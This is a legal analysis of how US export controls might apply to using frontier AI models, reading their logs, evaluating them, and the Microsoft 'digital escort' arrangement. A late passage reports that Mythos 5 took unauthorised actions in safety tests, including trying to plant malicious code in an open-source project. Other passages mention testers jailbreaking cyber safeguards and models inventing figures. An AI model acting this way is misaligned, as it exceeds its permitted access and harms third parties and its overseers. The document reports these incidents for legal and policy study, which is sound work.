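BIS told companies in 2014 that foreign customers who use a program running on someone else's server receive no software. Mayer Brown therefore calls the letter's approach a departure from BIS's consistent past position. In its full alert, available on Mondaq, the firm adds that the letter "appears to assume" a power over remote access that Congress was still considering whether to grant. The government could reply that where the weights are stored is a technicality, since a user abroad still gets the model's work, which is what makes it valuable or dangerous. That explains why people pay for AI, but it applies to any program that runs on someone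 else's server.

Mayer Brown calls the government's theory novel and warns clients how far it could extend, but does not say that the letter was unlawful. Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, and had to guess at its legal basis. He thought the legal framework "facially plausible" but found it "far from clear" that remote use of a model is an export.

### A foreign person in San Jose

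A foreign person's use of the model inside the United States can be an export even if nothing crosses a border, but only if it releases the model's technology. The Harvard Law Review essay is the firmest of the three commentaries on this point, calling it "a considerable stretch" to treat a prompt and its reply as a release. Without a release, the essay argues, Commerce had no authority to restrict foreign nationals in the United States.

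A release has to reveal technology or source code, and a user of Fable 5 sees only its answers, not its weights or code. A government lawyer might respond that the regulation covers "visual or other inspection" and that prompting a model is a way of inspecting it, much as an engineer can inspect an engine by running it on a test bench. Prompting can reasonably be called inspection, but it must still reveal technology to count as a release. A person who watches Fable 5 repair a thousand functions learns a good deal about what it can do but almost nothing about how Anthropic trained it.

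The essay also relies on BIS's 2016 statement that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release. That statement describes someone who could open a file but hasn't, so it does not quite fit a person prompting a model, who actually receives something. But it does support the simpler argument that if an engineer who could open the weights but never does has received no technology, neither has a customer who cannot open them.

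The essay also compares using a model with receiving object code. The deemed export rule doesn't cover object code, even though a skilled person can reverse-engineer it into something like the source code. If an employer in San Jose may give a Canadian colleague a complete working program as object code, it would be odd to treat letting her send questions to a program on a server as a deemed export, since that gives her much less.

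This argument has two limits. The exclusion applies to software, but BIS classified weights as technology in its 2025 rule. If a model is technology, the comparison is only an analogy. The exclusion also applies only inside the United States, so it doesn't cover Legion's developers in Toronto.

### Distillation

The Harvard essay expects Commerce to argue that prompting a model can amount to copying it. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a very large number of prompts, records the answers, and trains a second model to imitate them. If x is a prompt and y the strong model's answer, the developer adjusts the second model's weights θ to make this quantity as small as possible:

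L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(y | x)

Here p_θ(y | x) is the probability that the second model assigns to the recorded answer, and the sum runs over all the recorded pairs. Lowering L makes the second model more likely to give the strong model's answers. After enough training on enough pairs, the second model will also often answer new prompts much as the strong one would.

The strong model's weights do not appear in the formula, and the second model ends up with different weights, often fewer of them. Distillation therefore copies only the strong model's abilities, and does so imperfectly. A researcher who collects a complete record of activations, by contrast, can calculate the original weights.

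The commercial and security worry is still real. Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extract its models' abilities by asking them questions. If weights are controlled to keep a model's abilities from rivals, a rival that obtains most of those abilities this way defeats much of the purpose.

Distillation does not, however, show that every use of a model is a "release". It depends on large collections of answers, while Lutnick's letter, on the broad reading, required a licence before a foreign person could send a single prompt. A developer at Legion who asks for help with a few hundred functions collects far fewer answers than distillation needs. The Harvard essay makes the related point that object code stays outside the deemed export rule even though someone could laboriously reverse engineer it.

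BIS's 2025 rule on weights is further evidence against the argument. The rule made developers who trained on another model's answers count the computing power behind those answers, so BIS knew about distillation when it wrote the rule. BIS applied this requirement to the new model's weights and left use through an API unrestricted. If BIS had thought that answering prompts already released the first model, it would have had little reason to say it was imposing no new restrictions on APIs.

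A rule aimed at distillation could limit how many answers a customer may collect. It would not affect most of Legion's work.

### Safeguards that may fail

The other argument for treating use as an export is that some dangerous answers might themselves count as controlled technology, which Rozenshtein thinks is possible. Nobody can know in advance which prompt will get such an answer past the filters, so the government might claim it must restrict every foreign user. Rozenshtein says Commerce would have to justify such a broad ban as a precaution, by showing that Anthropic's safeguards were not good enough.

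David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities. The government had known about these before the launch, it said, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them. Legion sided with Anthropic in its complaint, arguing that all frontier models can review code for flaws.

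Even if Sacks was right about the danger, that would not show that using the model is an export. Under section 744.22(b), which Lutnick relied on, risk determines whether an export needs a licence, and that test applies only once there is an export. A conversation between a user in Toronto and a server in Virginia does not become a shipment of the model because it is dangerous.

The Harvard essay adds that a ban on all use would cover answers the model has not yet written, and BIS has said that potential access is not a release. A court might accept a broad precaution if dangerous answers were common and the filters were very weak. But Anthropic's customers were mostly asking for things like contract summaries and bug fixes.

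Distillation and weak safeguards are good reasons for Congress to give BIS power over the use of models. Under the current rules, the better view is that prompting a model does not export it to the user, whether the user is one of Legion's developers in Canada or a foreign person in the United States.

### Other legal routes

BIS could publish a classification for advanced models. Mayer Brown suggests the 0Y521 series, which BIS uses for temporary controls while it decides on a permanent entry. Developers would then know which technical thresholds worried the government, instead of learning about them from letters to a single company. A classification would not have avoided the "export" problem, although Harvard Law Review suggests it might have. A classification determines which items need a licence when someone exports them, so a company would still need to know whether a customer's prompt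 exports the item.

Treasury's sanctions are a closer fit in one respect, because some of its measures against Russia expressly cover "cloud-based services", while the EAR have no comparable wording for AI models. But IEEPA exempts "informational materials" from sanctions, which protects the flow of publications and similar works across borders. Legion used this exemption in paragraphs 80 to 84 of its complaint.

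Lutnick had cited the Export Control Reform Act, which has no such exemption, so Legion would first have had to show that IEEPA applied. IEEPA's exemption also traditionally protects works that already exist, such as a finished book or film, while Fable 5 generates each answer only after a customer asks for it. The EAR have their own list of exempt publications, including newspapers, sheet music and children's picture books, but a chatbot fits that list no better.

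The Harvard essay finds the EAR's exception for published software and technology more promising, calling it a "plausible out" for Anthropic. Under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software that is "published" is not subject to the EAR. The test adopted by the Bureau of Industry and Security in 2016 is whether the owner has made the technology or software available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Anthropic let the public use Fable 5 but never let anyone download the model or give copies to others. The exception therefore seems a poor fit for a closed model, however many subscribers it has. It would protect a model whose weights are free for anyone to download, and it may protect an answer that a user posts on a public website.

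### Using a model without logging in

So far the user has been someone who knowingly sends a prompt, but many people at companies that buy AI services never do. Legion, for example, was putting Fable 5 into the tools it sells. A lawyer who presses a button to draft a motion could be sending a prompt to Fable 5 without realizing it or having an account with Anthropic, and if she is French, she is a foreign person under the EAR.

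Mayer Brown says that, on a broad reading of the letter, foreign persons could trigger licence requirements by using AI services remotely, and foreign employees could do so by developing or maintaining a company's AI systems. On that reading, Legion had to worry about both its own developers and its customers' staff. Mayer Brown also offers a narrower reading, under which BIS was concerned only with these two models' offensive cyber abilities.

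Employees can use a model indirectly through their company's software. An internal tool may just be a web form that sends whatever an employee types to a model under the company's API key. A coding assistant in a programmer's editor sends nearby code to a model for suggestions, often while she types. If the assistant picks the model automatically, she may accept a suggestion without knowing which model produced it.

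Agents make the link between a person and a prompt much looser. An agent is a program that prompts a model for the next step, carries it out, and sends back the result, repeating until the task is finished. One instruction can lead to hundreds of prompts that nobody typed, and an agent that runs every night on a timer may have no human user. Many companies also use a router, which sends easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one, so an employee asking the same kind of question may reach a restricted model one day but not the next.

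### One bug report

Suppose the Canadian engineer leaves the model developer and joins an American bank in San Francisco, still on a work visa. She has no account with Anthropic. Suppose also that, contrary to what happened, Anthropic keeps serving Fable 5 to American companies while the June letter is in force. During that time, she reports in the bank's bug tracker that a payment form rejects names with accents.

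| Step | What the engineer knows | What Anthropic can see |
|---|---|---|
| She files the report | That she has reported a bug | Nothing |
| The tracker passes it to the bank's coding agent | That some automated system handles new bugs | Nothing |
| The router rates the bug as hard and chooses Fable 5 | Nothing | Nothing |
| The agent calls the model 40 times and runs tests between calls | Nothing | 40 requests under the bank's API key |
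| The agent attaches a repair to the report | What the repair says | Nothing |

No licence was needed for any of this if the letter covered only the weights. If it covered use, the answer depends on who the user was. Anthropic could argue that it served only the bank, which sent the requests and, as a US company, is not a foreign person. BIS would be unlikely to accept that, because a company could then avoid the control by putting an internal tool between its foreign staff and the model.

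BIS might instead treat the engineer as the user, since her report started the process and the result came back to her. Anthropic would then have needed a licence to answer requests that looked the same as those of her American colleagues. Only the bank could have told them apart, and only if its tracker, agent and router had all passed on who filed the report.

The engineer and the bank would have been at less risk than Anthropic, because the letter required only Anthropic to get a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could still have accused the bank of causing Anthropic's violation. A published rule would put the engineer and the bank at greater risk. Section 734.15(b) of BIS's regulations applies even to someone who causes a release unknowingly, so if use counted as release, the engineer could break such a rule by reporting a bug.

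Small changes to the example make it harder to identify a user. If an American colleague reviews the repair and closes the report before the engineer sees it, the model has received the engineer's words but she has received nothing from it. Even on the broad reading, it is hard to say what anyone released to her. If the engineer reads the repair while working in Toronto, the bank has exported a few lines of code to Canada, which probably needs no licence.

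If the American colleague files the report and the engineer only reads the repair the next day, the engineer has sent nothing to the model, directly or indirectly, but she has still read the model's answer, as a log reader would.

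## People who see the answers: log readers and evaluators

When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, it began keeping every prompt and answer for 30 days, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. It already stored consumers' conversations, so the change mainly affected business customers whose settings had left no record of theirs. Before the release, testers at Anthropic, outside firms and the American and British governments had read many more answers, some from versions without safeguards.

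An export control would clearly cover the log readers among these people only if it applied to the answers themselves.

### Who reads Anthropic's logs

Anthropic keeps the records because some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker may, for example, send hundreds of slightly different versions of one prompt, hoping that one gets past the filters. Software therefore examines the stored conversations together. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes automated review as the default and applies the policy to versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos.

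By default, nobody at Anthropic can read a stored conversation. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a restricted route, for example after the software has flagged it as potentially harmful. The system records each access in a log that the reviewers can't alter or suppress.

In an export case, Anthropic could use that access log to show exactly which conversations a foreign reviewer had opened. FLIR had no such record, so the State Department presumed that its foreign employees had read what their jobs required. Anthropic's log would protect the company over conversations the reviewer had not opened, but it would be good evidence against the company over those she had.

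Anthropic deletes the records after 30 days unless its software has flagged them or the law requires the company to keep them. CX Today's *Fable 5’s Double Exposure* mentions a possible two-year hold on flagged content. Flagged conversations, which a person is most likely to read, may therefore also be kept the longest.

Some log readers may work for a cloud company. When customers use the models through Amazon's Bedrock service, the stored conversations stay with Amazon. AWS's *Data retention* describes a setting under which Amazon's staff may review prompts and answers but the model's developer does not. With that setting, a foreign reviewer at Amazon could read exploit code written by a model without the developer knowing about her.

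Anthropic is also introducing a service that lets business customers keep the monitoring records in cloud storage they control. In the meantime, some eligible customers may use the Fable models with no stored records.

### What a customer's administrators see

Owners of an Enterprise account can download an audit log covering the past 180 days. According to Anthropic, each entry gives the time, the type of event and, where available, the user, the internet address and the device. An owner can see that someone created or deleted a conversation, but the export identifies it only by a code and leaves out its title and content. (The same help page lists the new name among the details recorded when a user renames a conversation, so some titles may get through.)

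The most senior administrator, the Primary Owner, can separately export the prompts and answers. The Primary Owner can also create keys that let other software fetch chats and files automatically, according to Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API*. *Compliance API* lists what the holder of a suitable key can retrieve, including full chats, uploaded files and transcripts of sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. The API is intended for security, legal and compliance teams. Customers with only a standalone developer account can retrieve the list of events but no content, though they may keep their own logs.

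Two colleagues who both "read the logs" may see different things. One may see only that an engineer started a conversation at 10:14, while the other reads all the code the model wrote for him.

A log reader's location matters too. If a bank's compliance team in Toronto fetches transcripts from a server in the United States, that is an ordinary export of the transcripts' contents to Canada, even if everyone on the team is American.

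### When an answer counts as technology

The EAR define technology by its content, so information necessary for developing a controlled item can qualify whether an engineer or a model wrote it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* builds on this to offer a theory of how export controls already apply to AI. A missile guidance design is as dangerous in a model's output as in a leaked document, and neither the EAR nor the ITAR exempts information because a machine generated it.

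The Law Reform Institute and a specialist who had previously analysed military items for the State Department tested whether models could produce such information. They asked publicly available models from four leading US developers straightforward questions, without jailbreaks. Every model produced information that would probably count as ITAR technical data in at least one category of military item. The institute has not published the categories. It didn't build anything to check the answers, and its results don't show how accurate they were or how often models produce such information.

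An answer generally needs a licence under the EAR's ordinary technology rules only if it contains information required for a controlled item. SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, explains that the controls apply only to technology required "for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions" of a specific item. A general account of how radar works may help a radar designer, but it isn't the information that enables a controlled radar to reach its controlled performance.

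In one exercise in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), six biologists, each paired with a specialist in language models, used Mythos 5 to plan how to protect crops against a hypothetical engineered plant disease. Information about protecting a crop is not generally required for producing the pathogen, but the same conversation could easily contain information that is.

The information must also be unpublished. Models learn largely from public text, and an answer that only repeats published information is outside the EAR. Just Security gives three reasons why this doesn't exempt every answer. A model can combine scattered facts into information that appears in no source, some of its training data may not be "published" in the legal sense, and an answer written for one user is not published just because anyone could have asked for it.

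The point about combining facts is the most important and the hardest to apply. Anthropic's chemistry testers found that Mythos 5 had trouble going beyond the published literature on threats without specialised prompting, which suggests that many of its answers would be exempt. But the biology testers praised its ability to combine findings from different fields, and the combined result may be unpublished. A reviewer could only tell which kind of answer she was reading by searching the literature.

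Finally, someone has to reveal the information to a foreign person. This clearly happens when an answer appears on a foreign reviewer's screen. If only software examines a conversation, nothing is revealed to anyone, so a foreign employee can maintain Anthropic's automated review without receiving any technology as long as she doesn't open the conversations.

Just Security argues that the developer of a closed model is the exporter of its answers, because the developer sets the safeguards and decides who may use the model. Civil penalties don't depend on fault, so a developer could be liable even when a user jailbroke the model.

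This is hard to reconcile with BIS's 2011 opinion on cloud providers, which let the providers' foreign staff monitor or screen "user-generated" technology without a licence. If a customer pastes a controlled chip design into a prompt, that opinion seems to protect the developer when a foreign reviewer reads it. On a literal reading, though, the reviewer might need a licence to read the model's answer, because the developer's model generated it, even though the customer asked for it.

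### Exploit code under the EAR

The EAR's entries on hacking tools come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls. In 2013, the group agreed to restrict items related to "intrusion software", roughly meaning programs that get past a computer's defences to take data or run outside commands. BIS first tried to adopt the controls in 2015 and received almost 300 comments, including substantial concerns about the effect on legitimate security research (BIS, 2022). The Wassenaar countries narrowed the controls in 2017, and BIS then adopted the narrower version.

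A company may be free to send a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software vulnerability) to a country but need authorisation to send an explanation of how to develop one. According to BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022), an exploit that is ready to run is not a controlled "cybersecurity item", even if it is unpublished. It normally falls into EAR99, which seldom requires a licence. The controls apply to software for generating, commanding or delivering intrusion software (entry 4D004) and to unpublished technology for developing it (entry 4E001.c).

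Entry 4E001.c doesn't apply to "vulnerability disclosure", which means reporting a vulnerability to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them so that they can fix it. It also doesn't apply to "cyber incident response", which means exchanging the information needed to deal with an attack.

A licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE) covers many other cases, including exports to many friendly governments and to most private recipients outside the countries that worry the United States most. The law firm Wilson Sonsini quotes BIS's aim of not "impeding legitimate cybersecurity research". A company cannot use ACE if it has reason to know that someone will use the item to break into a system without permission.

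Under BIS's guidance, the demonstration code that Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5 before the June controls was probably EAR99. If so, Amazon could have sent it to a colleague in France without a licence. Anthropic says Amazon's technique exposed only routine defensive work. Other models could write the same code, which weakens the case for controlling it but does not make it "published". Commerce was presumably more worried about what else the same technique might produce.

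### Classifying an answer before it exists

A developer can't classify a model's answer before the model writes it, the way an exporter can classify a machine tool before shipping it. Deciding whether technical information is controlled typically takes an expert hours, according to Just Security, and whether it needs a licence also depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can misstate. If developers instead blocked every subject covered by the EAR and ITAR, their models would be useless for much legitimate work in fields such as aerospace and manufacturing.

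This is a strong objection to making developers get a licence for each controlled answer a model gives the public, but it's weaker inside a company. The EAR cover oral exchanges of technology, even though nobody can classify a lunchtime conversation between two engineers before it happens either. Companies handle this by controlling who works on which project. That approach would suit a team that tests a model's knowledge of one kind of weapon, but it suits a general chatbot badly because the next question could be about anything.

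The objection hardly applies to logs, because the answer already exists and the company can have a US citizen look at it before a reviewer opens the conversation.

### A foreign reviewer opens a flagged conversation

Suppose the Canadian engineer is in her third job, reviewing logs in the developer's California office. The software flags a conversation in which a customer persuaded the model to write an exploit and explain how to develop others like it. Nobody has published the code or the explanation.

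| If the control covers | She reads the whole conversation | She sees only metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | No licence | No licence |
| Use of the model | Probably no licence, because she sent no prompt | No licence |
| Outputs that count as controlled technology, as the EAR arguably do now | Depends on the explanation and her nationality | No licence |
| Every output of a named model | Licence | No licence, unless the metadata include part of an answer |

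The exploit itself is probably EAR99 under the existing EAR entries, so the main question is how the explanation is classified. If it counts as technology for developing intrusion software, the exclusion for vulnerability disclosure may not apply, because the engineer is looking for misuse of the model and is not responsible for fixing the vulnerable program. The exclusion for incident response might apply if the conversation is part of an attack in progress.

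She doesn't need either exclusion, because BIS's national security controls on this technology cover every country except Canada. Her employer could generally rely on ACE for a French colleague. It could probably do so for a Chinese colleague too, since a table reposted by EACCNY, a New York chamber of commerce, lists deemed exports as an exception to ACE's limits on countries such as China. ACE is not available for Iran, even for deemed exports, so the employer would need a licence before an Iranian colleague opened the conversation.

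If a model's outputs can be controlled technology, the controls on hacking know-how mainly restrict log readers from a few countries, and only when a conversation explains something that nobody has published.

If the engineer reruns the customer's prompt to check whether a new filter catches it, she is doing an evaluator's work as well as reading logs, and a control on use would cover her.

### Evaluators cause the answers they read

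Section 734.15(b) of the EAR, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's wording, covers acts that cause a release of technology "to yourself". A foreign evaluator may do this by writing a prompt that draws out controlled technology. A foreign log reader may formally do the same by opening a log file that contains such technology, since opening the file reveals its contents to her.

In practice, log readers and evaluators have very different access to a model. A log reader sees only the answers to other people's requests, whereas an evaluator can ask follow-up questions, correct mistakes and try again. The developer may also have removed the safeguards from the version the evaluator is testing. A test of whether a model can write exploits is designed to produce them, so the evaluator's employer would find it hard to claim that it didn't expect them.

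Evaluators don't always see the output of the models they test, however. ExploitBench is a test built on 41 known vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 ran code of its choice on more than half of them, and software did all the grading. An evaluator who starts such a test and reads only the scores has caused the model to write dozens of exploits but hasn't seen any of them. Under the EAR's disclosure test, nobody has released the exploits to her, even if she could open the files at any time.

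A control on use would restrict many more evaluators than a control on outputs. In a private competition before Fable 5's launch, outside testers made 2,000 submissions trying to get past its cyber safeguards, and none succeeded. A foreign participant would have needed a license for every attempt under a control on use, while a control on only dangerous outputs would have applied to few or none of the attempts.

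Some people take part in evaluations as readers. In Anthropic's chemical and biological trials, outside experts graded plans that participants had developed with the model's help. The graders didn't have to prompt the model themselves, but they read answers that other experts had deliberately steered towards dangerous subjects.

### Why weapons tests carry the most risk

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* warns that a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber evaluation could release controlled information to whoever runs it. These evaluations deliberately test whether the model can produce such information, while in most other work it would appear only by accident.

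In Anthropic's chemical and biological tests, panels of specialists questioned an early version of the model about every stage of developing a weapon. The company had trained this version to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests. In one trial, five teams of three, each including a biologist with a doctorate, planned catastrophic scenarios. In another, seven chemists worked with the model on a novel chemical agent, while three others had only the internet.

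Anthropic found that the chemists with more expertise got more from the model. The people who run the best tests are therefore also the most likely to receive controlled information and to recognise it.

The testers also found arithmetic errors, and invented figures worded as confidently as sourced ones. A company could argue that a wrong instruction is not "necessary" for making anything, and so may not be technology. That defence is difficult to rely on, because the testers could tell good figures from bad only by recalculating them.

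The EAR are stricter about biology than about hacking. A company needs a licence to release technology for developing or producing listed pathogens and toxins to nationals of any other country, including Canada, and ACE doesn't apply. The Canadian engineer's employer could therefore show her the explanation of an exploit without a licence, but might need one before showing her an unpublished answer about producing a listed pathogen. Much nuclear technology falls under separate Energy Department rules.

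Information outside the control list can still be restricted. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, BIS can use its is-informed power to restrict otherwise uncontrolled technology if there is a risk that someone will use it to develop, for example, a missile. A company might therefore have to consider where an evaluator's notes go after a supervised safety test.

### What the ITAR add

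The ITAR take precedence over the EAR, and BIS notes in its FAQs that exploits for military offensive use may fall under the ITAR. If the exploit in the flagged conversation did, the engineer's employer could no longer treat it as EAR99 or rely on ACE for her French colleague.

The ITAR's exemption for public information is also narrower than the EAR's. It covers only information released through listed channels, such as bookshops, libraries and certain university research, so information that counts as published under the EAR may still be controlled under the ITAR.

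The difference is greatest for Chinese nationals, because the State Department's policy is to refuse licences for them. A developer cannot always know in advance whether a weapons test will produce EAR technology or ITAR technical data. Just Security suggests that developers may have to exclude Chinese employees from work designed to elicit weapons-related answers, such as certain biological tests, but not from working with models in general. That limit seems sensible. A Chinese researcher could still improve a model's coding or study its internals, though she would miss some of the most important safety work.

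The ITAR's rule on passwords and keys, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 120.56*, creates a separate problem for log readers. Suppose a developer encrypts its logs and one stored answer contains military technical data. Read strictly, the rule would require authorisation before a foreign reviewer received the key, even if she never opened that conversation.

The Law Reform Institute got export-controlled data by asking ordinary questions, so any large collection of logs may contain some. Just Security's article on model outputs says that neither the State Department nor BIS has issued authoritative guidance on them, so developers have to decide how strictly to apply the controls to their logs.

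### American and British government testers

Anthropic has promised designated US government partners early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with its technical staff working alongside the testers. This access raises few export problems, because the EAR have a licence exception for items going to US government agencies.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a harder case. Anthropic's *System Card* reports that AISI tested early versions of Mythos 5 on simulated computer networks, and that the model took over one of them from start to finish in six of ten attempts. AISI's testers also attacked the launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards and, within a few hours, found a jailbreak that produced answers to single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack.

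If any of those answers contained controlled know-how about intrusion software, ACE would probably have covered them, since it does not exclude the British government. ACE would not have covered military technical data or technology for producing a pathogen.

AISI has also received material other than answers. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic had given government researchers non-public versions of its systems, internal security information and data about its classifiers. A control limited to outputs wouldn't cover that material. The material might itself count as technology, but only if it were necessary for developing or using an item subject to the EAR.

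Anthropic then left AISI out of testing Mythos 5.1, which it launched on 1 September. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time, and that British officials saw signs of a wider protectionist shift among American companies. Later that month, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reported that both companies might keep more models from AISI.

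Export law doesn't obviously explain the decision. Lutnick had withdrawn his licence requirement two months earlier, and his letters never named Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had also let AISI test Mythos 5 while restricting that model's general use to selected American organisations.

Incidents in AISI's own tests may be another reason it did not receive Mythos 5.1. In 10 of 122 cyber test runs, AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In one case the model tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access and switched off the developer's cyber safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged failures in both security controls and the model's behaviour, and paused some external cyber evaluations. It has not said whether the incidents were why AISI did not receive the newer model.

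## Support staff who work through someone else: Microsoft's digital escorts

Log readers and evaluators open the records or send the prompts themselves, but a support engineer can sometimes do her job without touching the system, by telling someone else what to type. In July 2025 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported that Microsoft had worked this way for nearly a decade on cloud systems it ran for the US Defense Department. Engineers in China wrote the commands, and cleared workers in the United States, known as "digital escorts", entered them.

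The Defense Department treated this as a contracting and security matter under its own conditions for companies that sell it cloud services, so its decisions are not rulings on the EAR or the ITAR. But the people involved had to argue about whether a person has access to a system if he never logs in but directs someone who does. Export law has not settled that question.

### How the arrangement worked

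The department's cloud rules require anyone who works with its most sensitive unclassified data to be a US citizen, US national or permanent resident, but Microsoft relied on engineers in India, China and the European Union. Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who dealt with federal officials, told ProPublica that the department had raised the possibility of hiring US citizens to maintain the cloud directly. Microsoft thought this would cost too much, and Crowley called escorts "the path of least resistance".

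When a federal system needed work, an engineer in China filed an online ticket to take the job. An escort in the United States picked up the ticket and met the engineer on a Microsoft Teams call. The engineer briefly described the task, such as updating a firewall or reviewing logs to find a fault, and sent the commands. The escort then pasted them into the system.

Nobody has published the total number of people involved. One contractor, Insight Global, had about 50 escorts. One of them said that together they handled hundreds of interactions a month with Microsoft's staff in China. At least one other staffing firm supplied escorts. Microsoft later confirmed to ProPublica that it had used a similar arrangement in its Government Community Cloud, which serves other agencies.

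Accounts of what the engineers could see differ in emphasis. Microsoft said its global workers had "no direct access to customer data or customer systems". Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the escort system, said the escorts were mainly there to stop the engineers from viewing passwords, customer data and personal information. But ProPublica found that the engineers learned granular details about the federal cloud that a hacker could exploit. These accounts can all be true, because an engineer needs to know something about the system to find a fault, such as its error messages, and an escort can give him that without showing him a customer's files.

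### Why the escorts could not judge the commands

Insight Global advertised escort jobs starting at $18 an hour. Applicants needed a secret-level clearance, but technical skills were only "highly preferred" or "nice to have". Erickson said that if someone ran a script called "fix_servers.sh" that actually did something malicious, the escorts would have no idea. One escort was sure that someone would eventually catch a harmful update, but not that they would catch it before it did damage.

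Better training would have helped only to a point. The escorts' tasks varied widely, and according to Erickson, only the people who worked on a given Microsoft service knew enough to fix it. An escort who could understand and check every command could probably have done much of the repair herself, and Microsoft would have needed the engineer in China less.

Microsoft told ProPublica that it also used automated code reviews, and that an employee in the United States reviewed requests through an internal process called Lockbox. Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president, pointed to audit logs and thought the remaining risk was minimal. Erickson conceded that an escort couldn't prevent a foreign developer from doing something bad, but said the arrangement provided "a recording and a witness". That would help an investigator afterwards but do little to stop the developer. Nobody has shown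 publicly that any of the escorted engineers attacked the government's systems.

### What Microsoft and the department changed

Microsoft said within days that it had stopped using engineering teams in China for the department's cloud. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a two-week review of technology suppliers. In a post quoted by ProPublica, he wrote that foreign engineers from any country should "NEVER" maintain or access the department's systems. In August he announced a formal letter of concern to Microsoft. According to the Department of War, as the Defense Department now also calls itself, he also required an outside audit of the code that Chinese nationals had submitted and ordered a separate investigation into whether they had harmed the systems.

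Microsoft maintained that it had disclosed the arrangement. In a 125-page security plan from February 2025, which ProPublica obtained, the company wrote that a screened operator would provide "escorted access" to "non-screened personnel" who needed it. The company did not mention there that the unscreened people included foreigners working in China. The department's IT agency accepted the plan.

The department's new rules of September 2025 were milder than Hegseth's post. As ProPublica describes them, they barred personnel from adversarial countries but let other foreign engineers keep working under escort. The escorts had to be technically qualified in the relevant system. The cloud company also had to log the identities and countries of origin of both the escort and the person under escort, the commands they executed and the settings they changed.

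Congress added a ban to the annual defence law in December 2025. ProPublica reports that it covers direct and indirect access by people based in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) also describes it as covering people physically located in certain countries. GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025) instead says the ban applies to those countries' citizens, even when an American supervises them. A citizenship rule would exclude a Chinese citizen who works in Seattle but not a Canadian who works in Shanghai, and a location rule would do the reverse.

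In March 2026 the department's inspector general began the *Audit of Access to DoD Cloud Computing Environments by Contractors* (2026), which concerns contractors located in "countries of concern". On 30 June the department revised its cloud security guide again. InfusionPoints' *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026), a consultancy's analysis, quotes a sentence that treats all of a cloud company's personnel with access to the systems as administrators. They now need a Tier 3 background investigation, the level used for secret clearances. InfusionPoints reads the guide as allowing a company to escort cleaners or delivery workers through a building, but not to use an escort in place of eligibility for anyone who runs commands, views protected information or provides technical support. If that is right, the department no longer lets companies use digital escorts to get around its personnel rules, whatever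 country the engineer is in.

### Whether directing someone counts as access

Microsoft's defence depended on the word "direct". The department's IT agency at first made a similar argument, telling ProPublica that escorted experts had no "hands-on access" and only offered guidance to authorised administrators. That description is fair when the administrator understands the guidance and can refuse it. But when an escort pastes in commands she doesn't understand, the engineer decides what the system does. Under an ability test, he should count as having access to anything such a command could reach.

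The result is different under the disclosure test, because sending a command reveals nothing to the engineer. He receives information only when a result comes back, for example if the escort shares her screen or reads out an error message. The EAR would treat these as a visual inspection or an oral exchange, and either could be a release if it revealed controlled technology. With the engineer in China, sending him that technology would be an ordinary export. He might also be liable, because section 734.15(b) covers any act that causes a release. It could apply if his command brings a controlled file onto the shared screen, even though the escort typed it.

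Export rules would therefore focus on what the engineer received, while much of the alarm over the escorts was about what he sent in. In an August 2025 statement, the department told ProPublica that foreign engineers under escort might still be an acceptable risk for infrastructure support, depending partly on their country of origin, if they had "view-only" and not "hands-on" capabilities. Limiting engineers to viewing is a sensible precaution against sabotage, but under the EAR viewing can amount to a release, whereas typing a command without seeing the result does not.

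A definition of access can cover both. *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8* (Stefanik, 2025), a House Republican's proposal for the defence bill, defined direct access to include "proxy" or administrative means by which a person "can" modify, control or configure a system. It defined indirect access as obtaining information about the system's technical details, including its configuration, performance figures and access logs. The first definition is an ability test and the second is close to a disclosure test. "Proxy" probably meant a network relay, though a lawyer could try to stretch it to cover a human escort. Even if that failed, the engineers in China would have had indirect access as soon as an escort told them how a system was configured.

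Stefanik was concerned only with the Defense Department's clouds. The same definitions would be extremely broad if applied to an AI developer, because a graph of how fast a model answers is a performance figure.

The escort arrangement also shows that access logs can be incomplete evidence. If an employee works through a colleague, an ordinary log shows only the colleague's account, even if the employee read everything on the colleague's screen. The September 2025 requirement to record both people deals with this.

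### Three support jobs at a model developer

In her fourth job, the Canadian engineer answers tickets from the developer's business customers. "Support" there could mean any of three quite different kinds of work.

| Her work | Ability test | Disclosure test |
|---|---|---|
| Sees account details at a help desk | No access to the model or its answers, unless her tools can open conversations or sign in as the customer | Account details only |
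| Shares a customer's screen | Access to what the customer will open or type for her | Whatever appears on the screen |
| Restarts the servers that run the model | Often access to a great deal, through emergency permissions | Usually only status messages |

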